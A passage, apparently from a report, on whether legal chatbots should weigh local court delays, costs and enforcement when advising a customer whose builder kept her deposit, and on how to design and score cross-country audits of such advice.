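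Finally, a lawsuit can benefit people who have no part in it. Shavell gives an example in which an accident costs the victim $1,000 and a $10 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 1%. Suing costs the victim $3,000, so no victim sues, nobody takes the precaution, and the expected cost of accidents is $100. If victims did sue, potential injurers would take the precaution and the total expected cost would fall to $70, including $5,000 in legal costs for each remaining accident. The builder's customer may be in a similar position if the builder takes deposits from a dozen households, each of which would lose money by suing him.

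Shavell also gives an example in which lawsuits only waste money, because defendants could have done nothing to prevent the harm. He thinks private and public interests may roughly match in contract disputes, since the parties can agree in advance how to handle problems. That seems doubtful for a dispute over a bathroom, because few customers negotiate the terms on which they might later sue their builder.

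### The case against adjusting

V is lowest where courts are slow, expensive and bad at collecting judgments, which is also where people can least rely on their rights. A chatbot that followed the formula there would keep telling people to settle for small sums or give up. That might be good advice for one customer, but if every customer in town received it, builders could keep deposits with little fear of a claim. Shavell observes that people who might cause harm would have nothing to fear from a law that nobody ever used. A local lawyer advises a limited number of clients, but one popular chatbot could give the same discouraging answer to thousands of people.

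The formula also disadvantages poor people. Someone who needs money urgently has a higher discount rate, so the formula supports a lower settlement for the same claim. In the quick court, a customer with a rate of 50% should accept 172 less than one with a rate of 10%, even though the builder broke the same promise to both. A related problem, which Sadka and colleagues acknowledge, is that forecasts based on past cases carry forward any biases in those decisions. If courts have usually failed workers whose employers paid them in cash, the forecast for the next such worker will be low.

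A chatbot may also over-adjust, steering the customer away from a claim worth bringing because it knows only her country's reputation. Suppose her town has the invented quick court, but the chatbot assumes the slow one because of the country she named. If the builder has offered nothing and she drops the matter, the mistake costs her 1,051. This harm would fall mostly on people in countries with bad reputations. The evidence on whether models do stereotype countries this way comes later.

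A chatbot that takes corruption into account could also end up helping people take part in it. For example, the customer in the slow court might have legal aid, and a clerk might offer to cut her wait from six years to two for a bribe of 50. The formula would count the bribe as a cost, just like a filing fee, and the value of the case would rise from 345 to about 479. Even without telling her to pay, a chatbot might describe the bribe as a normal part of local procedure, which would encourage her to commit a crime and expose her to blackmail or prosecution.

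### The case for stating court conditions

Advice to sue that leaves out court conditions rests on the assumption that the court works reasonably well. In the slow court, a customer who followed that advice, refused an offer of 800 and went to trial would end up 1,005 worse off.

Chatbots often go much further than explaining the law and leaving the decision to a lawyer, so they do not avoid the problem that way. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), whose tests included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, classified 58% of responses as unauthorised legal practice, a category that includes drafting a court document around the user's own facts. A customer who receives a finished claim form and no mention of a six-year wait will reasonably take it as encouragement to file. Referring her to a lawyer is little help where she cannot find or afford one. Owens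 and colleagues argue that other systems fill the gap when legal aid disappears, and in those places a chatbot may be her only adviser.

The Mexican experiment suggests that realistic information can help. Sadka and colleagues gave randomly chosen litigants a forecast for their own case. In the first phase, about 6% of cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, compared with about 11% of those with one. The effect appeared only when the worker was in the room, apparently because lawyers did not pass the forecast on. The effect remained three and a half years later. Most of the extra settlements were in cases that workers would otherwise have lost.

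The benefits to workers were modest. Sadka and colleagues found no clear change in the average amount workers received. They found an improvement only on a measure that gives less weight to the largest awards, and only when the worker had been present. In a later phase, they gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer. Two months later, these workers were more likely to have settled and less likely to report trouble paying for food or basic services. These results support telling people what to expect from a court, but not giving every worker in Mexico the same discouraging average.

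The best answer to the objections is to state court conditions with a source and a date, and to keep the court route and its deadline in view. For the customer in the slow court, a good reply might contain the following:

- The builder owes her the deposit, and she can sue for it.
- The court's own figures for last year suggest a wait of about six years, and many winners collect only part of what the court awards.
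- Legal aid could make the claim worth bringing, and she should check whether she qualifies before deciding.
- The builder's 800 is probably better than a trial if he pays at once, but she should not give up her claim until the money arrives.
- If the deadline for filing is close, she may need to file while they negotiate.
- If an official asks for a bribe, she should not pay, and she can report it to a named body outside the court.

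The chatbot should not give a deadline it has guessed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) suggests that a legal assistant explain the general filing steps but decline to state the deadline until it knows the jurisdiction and the event that triggered the deadline. It would also help for the chatbot to give a source and date with any figure about court conditions. The customer could then check whether the figure is current and applies to her town and type of claim, which offers some protection against stereotypes. If the chatbot has no such figure, it can say so and tell her what to ask the court.

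The chatbot can still give advice when figures are missing. Suppose the customer might face either of the two invented courts, and the chatbot can't tell which. If the builder has offered nothing, suing is worthwhile on average when the chance of getting the quick court is above about 16%. If the builder has offered 800, that chance has to be above 80%. The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but in general a country's poor reputation is a weak reason to abandon a claim when the customer would otherwise get nothing, and a better reason to accept a decent offer.

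### Where the two sides still disagree

Both sides could accept that reply until it favours the 800. An opponent of adjustment might want the chatbot to mention the six-year wait without changing the route it recommends. Supporters would answer that the wait is hardly worth mentioning if it can never affect what the customer should do. The supporters have the better argument when there is a real offer and good local evidence, but the opponents' caution seems right when there is only a national average.

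They also disagree about whose interests count. If the chatbot should serve only the customer, it should help her avoid a lawsuit that will lose her money. If it should also care about the builder's next customer, it has some reason to encourage her to sue. A fair compromise is to tell her that a claim, or a complaint to a regulator, might protect others but that she would bear the cost. It is hard to defend steering her into spending 600 for the public good without telling her.

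The remaining disagreement is about how people would react to a warning about slow courts. Opponents expect it to scare off people with strong claims, while supporters expect it mainly to prevent bad lawsuits and improve settlements. The Mexican results favour the supporters, but those workers received forecasts for their own cases, and many remained confident. Workers who had not yet hired a lawyer put their chance of winning at 89% on average before seeing the forecast, and lowered it by only six percentage points afterwards. A general warning about a country's courts contains less information about the user's own case and could have a different effect. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which people with real disputes see such a warning, then recording who files, who settles and who lets the deadline pass.

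## How can the same dispute be posed in different countries?

To find out whether a chatbot fits its advice to the courts, a tester can send it the builder dispute many times, changing only what the customer says about where she lives and how her court works. Every version below starts with the same invented message:

> I hired a builder to redo my bathroom and paid him a deposit equal to two months of my wages. He never started the work and has stopped answering my calls. I have the signed contract, the bank record of my payment and his messages agreeing to a start date. He is still in business and owns a van. Should I sue him, or do something else?

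The tester then adds one of these endings.

| Version | Text added to the message |
| --- | --- |
| No country | Nothing |
| Country named | "I live in Italy." |
| Country implied | "I live in Bologna and paid him in euros." |
| Conditions only | "According to my local court's latest figures, a claim like this takes about six years from filing to payment. It would cost me 30% of the deposit, and I can't get legal aid. On average, people who win there collect half of what they are owed." |
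| Country and conditions | "I live in Italy." followed by the same court figures |

The figures come from the invented slow court, not from Italy, and give the customer's costs as a share of her deposit. Each of the two versions with court figures also needs a copy with the invented quick court's figures. Under the earlier assumptions, if the builder makes no offer, going to trial is worthwhile in the quick court but a mistake in the slow one. A model that takes account of court conditions should therefore give different advice about going to trial.

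A real customer would probably mention the sum she paid, but then only the implied-country version would contain it. The city and currency together also have to identify a single country. Pounds or dollars would show whether Birmingham is the one in England or the one in Alabama, but rupees would not show whether Hyderabad is the one in India or the one in Pakistan.

### What each comparison shows

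The simplest comparison is between the slow and quick courts with no country named. If the model recommends suing equally often in both, it is not using the facts the customer gave it, and better knowledge of Italian courts would not help her.

Comparing answers to "I live in Italy" and "I live in England" comes closest to what real users would experience, but it is the hardest comparison to interpret because the law, the courts and the country's reputation all change together. Comparing answers to a prompt that names Italy with answers to one that mentions only Bologna and euros shows whether the model works out the country from clues. Answers to a prompt that gives no hint of the country show which country's courts the model assumes.

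The most useful comparison for finding out what went wrong is between naming a country alone and naming it with its court figures. Suppose the customer says only that she lives in Italy, and the model recommends suing. It may lack information about how long Italian cases take, or it may have that information and not use it. If it still recommends a trial after she states the figures, it is not using facts it has. If it changes its advice, it can use the facts, but the tester still needs to find out whether it already had them. A direct question in a separate chat would help, such as "How long does a claim for a small debt usually take in Bologna, and how much do winners usually collect?"

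| Answer to the direct question | Advice with the country only | Advice with the court figures added | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, or none | Sue | Avoid a trial | The model lacks the facts but can use them |
| Right | Sue | Avoid a trial | The model has the facts but does not use them until the customer raises them |
| Right | Sue | Sue | The model has the facts and gives them too little weight |
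| Wrong, or none | Avoid a trial | Avoid a trial | The model may be relying on the country's reputation or on a difference in law |

For this comparison, the tester should replace the invented figures with real ones for that court and type of claim. The real figures also have to be bad enough to change the best choice. Otherwise "sue" may be the right answer for Italy, and the first row would describe a model that knew too little but still gave good advice.

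Stating the figures also draws attention to them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, warns that details in a prompt can become artificially salient. A customer who brings up a six-year wait may also sound as if they want permission to give up. The tester can check for these effects by adding a harmless sentence about the court instead, such as "My local court is a ten-minute walk away and opens at nine." If that also makes the model less likely to recommend suing, part of the effect comes from merely mentioning the court.

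### When the court contradicts the country's reputation

To detect stereotyping, the tester gives Italy the quick court:

> I live in Italy. According to my local court's latest figures, a claim like this takes about six months from filing to payment. It would cost me 7.5% of the deposit, and I can't get legal aid. On average, people who win there collect 90% of what they are owed.

The model should recommend suing here about as often as it does when given the same figures with no country named. If it recommends suing in 90% of runs without a country but in 60% with Italy, it is over-adjusting, because it advises against suing more often even though the claim is worth bringing in the customer's own court. Nigeria may be a more important case than Italy, because it has a worse reputation for the model to rely on and testers have fewer local figures to correct the model with.

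Such a gap could have causes other than stereotyping. Italian law might require an extra step before filing, so the tester could add to every version that the customer has a clear right to her money and can file at once. The stated figures might also conflict with what the model learned in training. If it learned that Italian civil courts have a disposition time of 584 days, there is some reason to question a wait of six months, and the model could reasonably suggest that she check.

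Pairing England with the slow court helps to distinguish general doubt about surprising figures from stereotyping. A model that discounts such figures for both countries probably does so only because they are surprising. If it readily accepts unfavourable figures for an English court but discounts favourable ones for an Italian or Nigerian court, stereotyping is the more likely explanation.

### How comparative lawyers keep a problem constant

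Comparative lawyers have long had to decide what to hold constant when comparing two legal systems. One of their main methods, functionalism, is to start from a practical problem and compare how each system deals with it. Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, explains that institutions are comparable if they serve similar functions, even if their legal doctrines differ or they are not legal institutions. In his example, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and insurance can both compensate accident victims.

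For the builder's customer, the equivalents might be a small claims court in one country, a consumer tribunal in another and a trade association's guarantee fund in a third. The message asks whether she should sue "or do something else" because a question only about the small claims court would leave out the tribunal and the fund.

Konrad Zweigert, the best-known advocate of functionalism, proposed that comparatists presume similarity, reasoning that every society faces similar needs and must have institutions that meet them. Functionalism's many critics answer that this presumption leads researchers to look for evidence that confirms it, favours similarity over difference and leaves out cultural detail. Michaels defends the narrower claim that two institutions can be equivalent in solving one problem while differing in every other way.

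Michaels also accepts that some problems exist only in certain societies. A country without capital markets, for instance, does not face the problem of protecting shareholders. Similarly, the builder dispute would be a poor test in a place where customers pay only for finished work. A tester should ask a lawyer in each country whether the dispute is an ordinary one there. Michaels considers functionalism a strong tool for comparing laws but a weak one for evaluating them, so it is less useful for grading the answers.

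For *Courts* (2003), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues asked law firms in 109 countries to describe, step by step, how a landlord would evict a tenant who had not paid rent and how someone would collect on a bounced cheque. Two lawyers from different departments of each firm had to approve the answers. Even these simple disputes took more than 200 days on average. The researchers specified the amount of the claim, the parties and the merits of each side's case, because different circumstances lead to different procedures. They also told the firms to assume no settlement, which a test of advice cannot do, because the model might recommend negotiation.

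### What has to stay the same

A claim of $2,000 might be a few weeks' pay in one country and a year's pay in another, so the tester should set the claim's size relative to income. The World Bank's standard business dispute, over custom-made furniture, does this except in poor countries. Doing Business' *Enforcing Contracts methodology* sets the furniture's value at twice the country's yearly income per head or $5,000, whichever is greater. Where income per head is $1,000, the claim is therefore worth five years' income instead of two.

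The World Bank's newer B-READY project sets the claim at 20 times yearly income per head. The customer's deposit is two months' wages, or about a sixth of a year's pay, so if wages are close to income per head, the B-READY claim is about 120 times as large. Maroz (2026), in *Methodology Workshops Dispute Resolution*, explains that time and cost can vary substantially with the value of a claim, so B-READY's results are a poor source for the court figures in her prompt.

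The evidence must also be equally strong in each country. Doing Business fixed the result as well by assuming that the judge finds entirely for the seller, the buyer does not appeal, and the seller collects in full by auctioning the buyer's property. It also leaves out bribes. These assumptions make court times easier to compare, but they remove failed enforcement and corruption, which could decide whether the customer should sue. Her message specifies the evidence but not the outcome. A local lawyer should still check that a bank record and phone messages would carry similar weight in each country's courts.

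Forums in different countries are comparable if people there would normally use them for such a claim. The World Bank sets its furniture dispute in the court that most litigants would choose in the country's largest business city. The customer's claim might fall under the small claims limit in one country and above it in another, where she would face a slower and more formal procedure. The tester can lower the deposit everywhere until the claim falls under every country's limit, or accept the difference and record it.

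Language can also distort the comparison. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study by Li and Qi (2025) that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese people and English prompts to simulate Americans, so the differences could have come from either culture or language. The remedy is to use both languages for both groups. Here the tester would write both the Italian and the English dispute in each language. India and Nigeria are easier, since many people in both countries would write to a chatbot in English anyway.

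Even a careful prompt leaves some details unstated. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) demonstrated with GPT-4 that a model's assumptions about such details can vary with the feature under test. For example, the model might assume that the builder is an unregistered sole trader if the customer names Nigeria, but an insured company if she names England. The advice could then differ because of these assumptions, even if the model did not take the courts into account.

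People also fill gaps this way. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country "a democracy" changed what respondents believed about its location. They recommend placebo tests, which check beliefs that a change in wording should not affect. After the model gives its advice, the tester could ask it whether the builder is insured and whether he runs a registered company. If the answers vary with the country, the prompts do not present the model with the same dispute.

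Adding the missing details helps only partly. In these survey experiments, adding them corrected people's beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but left other beliefs unbalanced. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract did not work. The tester should therefore state the few details most likely to matter, such as whether the builder is insured.

### An example: Los Angeles, London and Sydney

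*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal information, comes close to this design. It explicitly used functionalism to compare models' knowledge of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The researchers took 100 problems from posts on r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, with 25 in each of four areas: housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each problem in two or three neutral sentences, removed clues to its origin, such as "DMV" (an American vehicle licensing office), and then set it in all three cities.

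The models were late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to answer the question, name the exact legal provision that supported its answer and summarise that provision. The researchers ran every combination of problem, city and model ten times and kept the most frequent answer for each, which left 900 answers to check.

Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They classed an inaccurate summary as a minor hallucination if most of the substance was right, as when it cited the wrong subsection, and as a major one otherwise. On the answers both lawyers checked, their agreement score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

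| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Any hallucination, counting only answers that cited a law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| London | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Sydney | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out the 86 answers in which a model said that no written law applied, 75 of which came from Gemini. Including them does not change the order of the cities. The city also mattered more than the model, since the three models' overall rates ranged only from 0.52 to 0.56.

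Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the differences between cities were larger than chance would normally produce. With three cities, a result above 5.99 is significant at the usual 5% level. They got 14.99 for all hallucinations and 32.07 for major ones.

However, the test treats the 900 answers as independent, although each problem appears nine times (three cities and three models). The models may well fail on the same problems, and all three cited the same law about 40% of the time. If they always succeeded and failed together, there would be only 300 independent answers, and the test statistics would fall to a third of their size, about 5.0 for all hallucinations and 10.7 for major ones. Only the difference in major hallucinations would then still be significant.

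This is an extreme case. Using the same problems in every city can make a comparison more precise if the analysis accounts for the matching. A better test would keep all nine answers to a problem together, for example by repeatedly drawing random sets of problems, each with all its answers, and recalculating the rates. The same applies to the builder dispute, where dozens of answers would come from one story.

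The source of the problems may also have favoured Los Angeles. Whoever wrote a post was probably American and had a problem that American law recognises, and deleting "DMV" from the post does not change that. A few large Californian codes cover most subjects, so answers for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A model might also find it easier to name the right law there, even if it knew no more about the substance.

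The study's main limit for litigation advice is that its questions covered what the law says rather than whether to sue. Its models were also about two years old by October 2026, so its rates are better evidence that place can matter than of how often current chatbots make mistakes.

### Keeping the law the same

Changing the country also changes the law, however the builder's story is worded. The best remedy is to compare a slow court with a fast one in the same country. Milan and L'Aquila could be one pair, since their delays have changed very differently since 2019. The tester can replace "I live in Italy" with "I live in Milan" or "I live in L'Aquila" and see whether the advice changes. In England, the Ministry of Justice's figures for individual county courts would allow the same comparison.

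This works less well in federal countries. American states have different laws, so a tester comparing two American cities should choose courts in the same state. Two cities can also differ in wages, builders' habits and how easily people find a lawyer.

Models may also know much less about the smaller place. In the Sydney answers that Curran and colleagues checked, the hallucination rate was 39% when the models cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia. All 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, a state law, contained a hallucination. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found a similar pattern in older models' answers about American federal case law. The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts, where cases start. Among the regional appeals courts, they did best on those that people commonly see as more influential.

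If a model gives the same advice in Milan and L'Aquila, it may lack information about L'Aquila's court. Adding each court's real figures to the prompt would show whether the model can use them. Comparing a prompt that gives slow figures with one that gives quick figures, both including "I live in Italy", also holds national law constant, but it tests only how the model uses facts it is given.

A stricter version borrows an idea from Dafoe and colleagues, who built a chance event into their scenarios so that respondents had less reason to connect the feature under test with anything else. The customer could write:

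> I live in Italy. Last year the government redrew the court districts, and the new boundary runs down the middle of my road. My side now belongs to a court where a claim like this takes six years.

In the matching prompt, her side belongs to a court that takes six months. Her country, town, income and builder are the same, and she did nothing to end up with that court. In the survey experiments, this approach tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs. But here, an unusual story could lead the model to discuss the boundary change instead of the builder.

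### Running the prompts

Testers need more than one answer to each prompt, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked 500 hard questions 20 times each, using the same three model versions as *Place Matters*. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

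The questions came from American appeals on which the judges had disagreed, so a simple claim against a builder might get more consistent answers. But a legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound legal analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments, which could easily happen with a question like "should I sue?"

Suppose a model recommends suing the builder in 70% of runs, whatever the country. A tester who ran the Italian and English prompts once each would get two different recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and might wrongly conclude that the model was adjusting to the courts. The margin of error on the difference would still be about 28 percentage points with 20 runs of each prompt, and about 13 with 100.

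The tester should keep the answer from every run, because the result is the share of runs that recommend suing. Curran and colleagues found that answers that recurred more often across their ten runs were less likely to contain hallucinations. But consistency is weaker evidence of good advice, because a model whose advice doesn't depend on court conditions could recommend suing every time.

Running the builder dispute more times also cannot show how a model handles a withheld wage or a broken lease. For five countries, the full design needs 23 prompts per dispute: three without a country and four for each country. At 20 runs per prompt, one model would produce 460 answers per dispute, or 11,500 for 25 disputes.

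Before running all of these, the tester should try changes that shouldn't affect the advice. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), a paper on simulated consumer choices, recommends starting with a single detail such as a line break or a synonym. If replacing "builder" with "contractor" changes the advice as much as replacing Italy with England, the difference between countries is little evidence that the model is responding to the country. The paper also recommends writing down beforehand which changes should affect the answer and which only reword the question.

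The way the tester reaches the model can also affect the answers. A chatbot app may add a system prompt, which is a set of company instructions hidden from the user. It may also use the tester's approximate location, language settings or earlier chats. A tester in London who sends the no-country message through an app could therefore be revealing her country without knowing it. Developers can usually avoid this by sending prompts through the model's programming interface (API), with no location and the same system prompt every time.

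Results from the API may not match what customers see in the app, so a thorough audit would test both. For the app, the tester needs new accounts with memory switched off and internet connections in several countries. The tester could then send the Italian prompt from both Italy and England to see whether the connection's location changes the answer even when the customer has stated where she lives.

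The tester should do separate runs with web search on and off. With search off, the named-country prompt tests what the model learned in training. With search on, it also tests whether the model looks up the local court without being asked and finds a reliable, current figure. The tester should save the search terms, the pages and the date, because the same prompt could lead to different pages a week later.

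Companies sometimes update their models without obviously changing the name. If the tester runs all the Italian prompts one week and all the English ones the next, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the country. Running the prompts in random order and recording the exact model version with every answer reduces that risk.

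## How can the answers be scored?

To turn the model's written answers about the builder dispute into numbers, a grader first asks three questions about each of the five court conditions (delay, cost, legal aid, corruption and enforcement).

| Question | Possible marks |
| --- | --- |
| Does the answer mention the condition? | Yes; no |
| Is the statement accurate for this court? | Yes; no; cannot check |
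| Does the answer give the condition as a reason for its route, or for the order or timing of the steps? | Yes; no |

The grader then records the recommended route, the country whose courts the answer assumes, and whether the answer asks for a missing fact that could change the advice. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal consultations with lay people, already gives credit for follow-up questions about decisive facts.

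Graders agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, according to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing. Yes-or-no marks lose some detail. Nagl also recommends scoring "uncertain" separately from "not met", which matters for Nigeria and India, where a tester may have no local figure to check a statement against.

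### Three answers to the builder dispute

Suppose the customer names her town, and its court is the invented slow one. A claim takes six years and costs her 30% of the deposit, she can't get legal aid, and winners collect half of what they are owed on average. The builder has offered nothing. At the earlier discount rate of 10% a year, half the deposit in six years' time is worth only about 28% of the deposit today. That is less than the 30% she would spend, so a trial would leave her worse off than dropping the matter, even if she were certain to win. All three answers are invented. The silent answer leaves out the court:

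> The builder has broken the contract and owes you the deposit. Write to him, give him 14 days to pay, and file a claim if he doesn't.

The patient answer mentions delay and still tells her to sue:

> You have a strong claim. Cases in your court take about six years, so you will need patience. Send a written demand, then sue him.

The adjusting answer recommends something else:

> He owes you the money, but I wouldn't take this to trial. It would take about six years and cost nearly a third of the deposit, you can't get legal aid, and most winners there collect nothing. I would complain to the builders' trade association and offer to accept part of the deposit if he pays now. I would also check the filing deadline so that you don't lose your claim.

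| Item | Silent answer | Patient answer | Adjusting answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Not mentioned | Accurate, not a reason for the route | Accurate, a reason for the route |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Accurate, a reason for the route |
| Legal aid | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Accurate, a reason for the route |
| Corruption | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
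| Enforcement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Inaccurate, a reason for the route |
| Route | Sue | Sue | Complain and negotiate |

The adjusting answer recommends a sensible route but is wrong that most winners collected nothing, because the average share could not then be as high as half. None of the answers mentions corruption, which is fine because nothing suggests that the builder could influence this court.

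The tester should not add the marks into a total. An answer that listed all five conditions accurately and then advised the customer to sue would get a high total, even though going to trial in this court is worse for the customer than dropping the matter.

The reasons a model gives in a single answer also may not have determined the route it recommended. The tester can check this by comparing the answer with answers to the matched prompt that gives the quick court's figures. If the model still advises against a trial there, it has not adjusted its advice to the court's conditions, whatever reasons it gave. Changing one figure at a time would show which condition the recommended route depends on.

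### Who decides what the best route is?

The sheet needs a reference answer for each dispute in each country. The tester could ask five people per country, a mix of practising lawyers and legal-aid workers, to read the customer's message and the local court figures. Each person would work alone, choose the best route and list any other reasonable routes. They would also say whether their advice would change if the local court were as quick and cheap as the invented quick court, which helps separate the effect of the courts from the effect of the law.

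These people have to be local. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reviewed the grading criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, for use in Japan. Over 60% of the criteria needed changes or did not fit Japanese medicine at all, although most of the test's conversations did fit. Criteria for grading advice about courts are probably no easier to reuse in another country.

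Experts will sometimes disagree, and averaging their views can produce one that none of them holds. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners grade the same 15 exam answers. The examiners largely agreed on two of the three questions. On the third, the official rules did not specify how to grade a correct conclusion that left out a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The average would be about 5, which all three would consider wrong.

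There is no midpoint between suing and dropping the matter, so the tester should keep the experts' choices as a range rather than average them. If three of five Italian experts would first complain to a trade association, one would negotiate and one would sue, all three routes are defensible, and the tester should record how many experts chose each. German examination law has a similar rule. As Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model solution.

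Experts sometimes disagree because the question leaves out information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors grading chatbot answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. If one expert assumes the customer can wait for her money and another assumes she needs it for rent, the tester should specify which is true and ask both again. This will not remove all the disagreement, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation among the doctors.

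National panels may also differ in temperament. If Italian lawyers are more cautious than English ones, their reference answers will differ even where the courts do not. All the panels should therefore also judge the same few cases, such as those set in the invented quick and slow courts, with no country named. Large differences on those cases would mean that the panels have different standards.

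### The 15-country study of free chatbots

The experts who set the reference answers should not grade the chatbots, because they may favour answers that resemble their own. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) separated the two jobs in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, which covered two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, such as elections in Egypt and immigration in the United Kingdom. One group of experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference text on each topic. A second group, who could consult these texts, graded what eight free chatbots wrote on the same topics in 2025, in English and local languages.

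The graders gave marks from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Average accuracy ranged from 3.75 to 4.38 across the countries, with Brazil and Egypt highest. Balance was lowest in Peru (3.38), followed by France and India (both 3.50). Across all four scales, Grok averaged 4.59 and Gemini 4.35, while DeepSeek averaged 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63.

The graders' comments are more relevant to litigation than the marks. The chatbots described institutions well but often left out how they work in practice. On Romanian hospitals, for example, they covered the funding system, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely omitted the hospital fires and infection scandals behind much of the public's distrust. A chatbot that explains contract law well but leaves out the six-year wait would make a similar mistake. But the study included no requests for advice and did not cover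 civil courts, so it is not evidence that chatbots make this mistake about those courts.

Differences between graders may explain part of the differences in scores between countries. Dragomir and colleagues do not report how many graders marked each answer or how often they agreed. On every scale, the published country averages are consistent with 16 whole-number marks per country, one for each chatbot on each topic (for example, the United Kingdom's 4.69 for neutrality is 75 ÷ 16). If each answer received only one mark, one strict grader could lower a whole country's score. The graders also sent the prompts, so they probably knew which chatbot had written each answer. A litigation audit should hide the model's name from graders, have at least two people grade a sample of answers in each country, and publish how often they agree.

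### Two rates over country pairs

The tester can use the reference answers to count how often the model changes its route when it should. The unit of scoring is a country pair, which is the same dispute set in two countries. The model should change its route between the two if most experts in one country chose a different route from most experts in the other, and gave court conditions as the reason.

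- The needed-change rate is the share of pairs needing a change in which the model's route changes.
- The false-change rate is the share of the other pairs in which the model's route changes.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 pairs, experts want a change of route in 60. The model changes its route in 18 of those 60, a needed-change rate of 30%, and in 4 of the other 40, a false-change rate of 10%. It is somewhat sensitive to the right differences, because it changes its route three times as often where experts want a change, but it misses 42 of the 60 needed changes.

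A single accuracy figure would hide this. The model matches the experts on 54 pairs (18 changes and 36 non-changes). A model that changed its route in every pair would match them on 60 and score higher, even though its false-change rate would be 100%.

The direction of each change also matters. If experts would sue in England and complain to a regulator in Italy, a model that recommends the reverse has changed its advice between countries but is wrong in both. If 3 of the 18 changes go the wrong way, the rate of correct changes is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%, which the tester should report alongside the 30%.

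The range in the experts' judgments also carries over to these rates. Suppose only a narrow majority wanted a change in 10 of the 60 pairs, and the model changed its route in 2 of those. If the 10 are counted as needing no change, the model changed its route in 16 of the 50 pairs that needed a change (32%) and 6 of the 50 that didn't (12%). The tester can report ranges of 30–32% and 10–12%, so the experts' disagreement hardly affects the result in this case.

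Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) developed the closest existing measures in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They noticed that a model could score perfectly on 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests by treating all social groups alike, even though the law sometimes requires different treatment. One of their questions asks which item a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear. American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab. A test that rewarded identical advice in every country would have the same flaw, because it would favour models that ignore differences between national courts.

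Their first measure, DiffAware, is the share of questions calling for different treatment that the model gets right, which is close to the rate of correct changes. Their second, CtxtAware, is the share of the model's distinctions that were justified. In the invented audit, ignoring direction, that would be 18 ÷ 22, or 82%. This figure depends heavily on how many pairs need a change. If only 10 of the 100 pairs needed one and the model's two rates stayed the same, the model would make 3 needed changes and 9 false ones, and CtxtAware would drop to 25%. The false-change rate would still be 10%, so it is easier to compare between audits.

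### How much change is chance?

Some route changes would occur by chance even if the country made no difference. In the earlier example, where the model recommends suing in 70% of runs whatever the country, single runs for two countries would give different routes 42% of the time. Running each prompt 21 times and comparing the most common routes reduces this to about 5%.

The tester can measure chance variation by sending each prompt in two batches and counting how often the most common route differs between them. If it differs for 8% of prompts, the false-change rate of 10% is barely above chance, but the needed-change rate of 30% is well above it. The tester should also publish the share of runs that recommend each route, because the shares can change a lot while the most common route stays the same. For example, a model might recommend suing in 95% of runs for England and 55% for Italy.

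Each prompt needs to be repeated on every model, because one model's results may not show which questions another answers inconsistently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the three late-2024 models they tested were mostly unstable on different legal questions, with correlations between models of only 0.12 to 0.18.

### Why 100 pairs are not 100 independent results

Five countries make ten possible pairs, so 100 pairs could come from just ten disputes. If something in the builder's story makes a model insist on suing, it will probably do so in all ten pairs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, gives a standard formula for the resulting loss of information, called the design effect:

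design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average number of results per dispute, and ρ is how similar results from the same dispute are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The 60 pairs that need a change average six per dispute. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the 60 pairs carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. The 95% interval around the needed-change rate then widens from roughly 18–42% to 12–48%.

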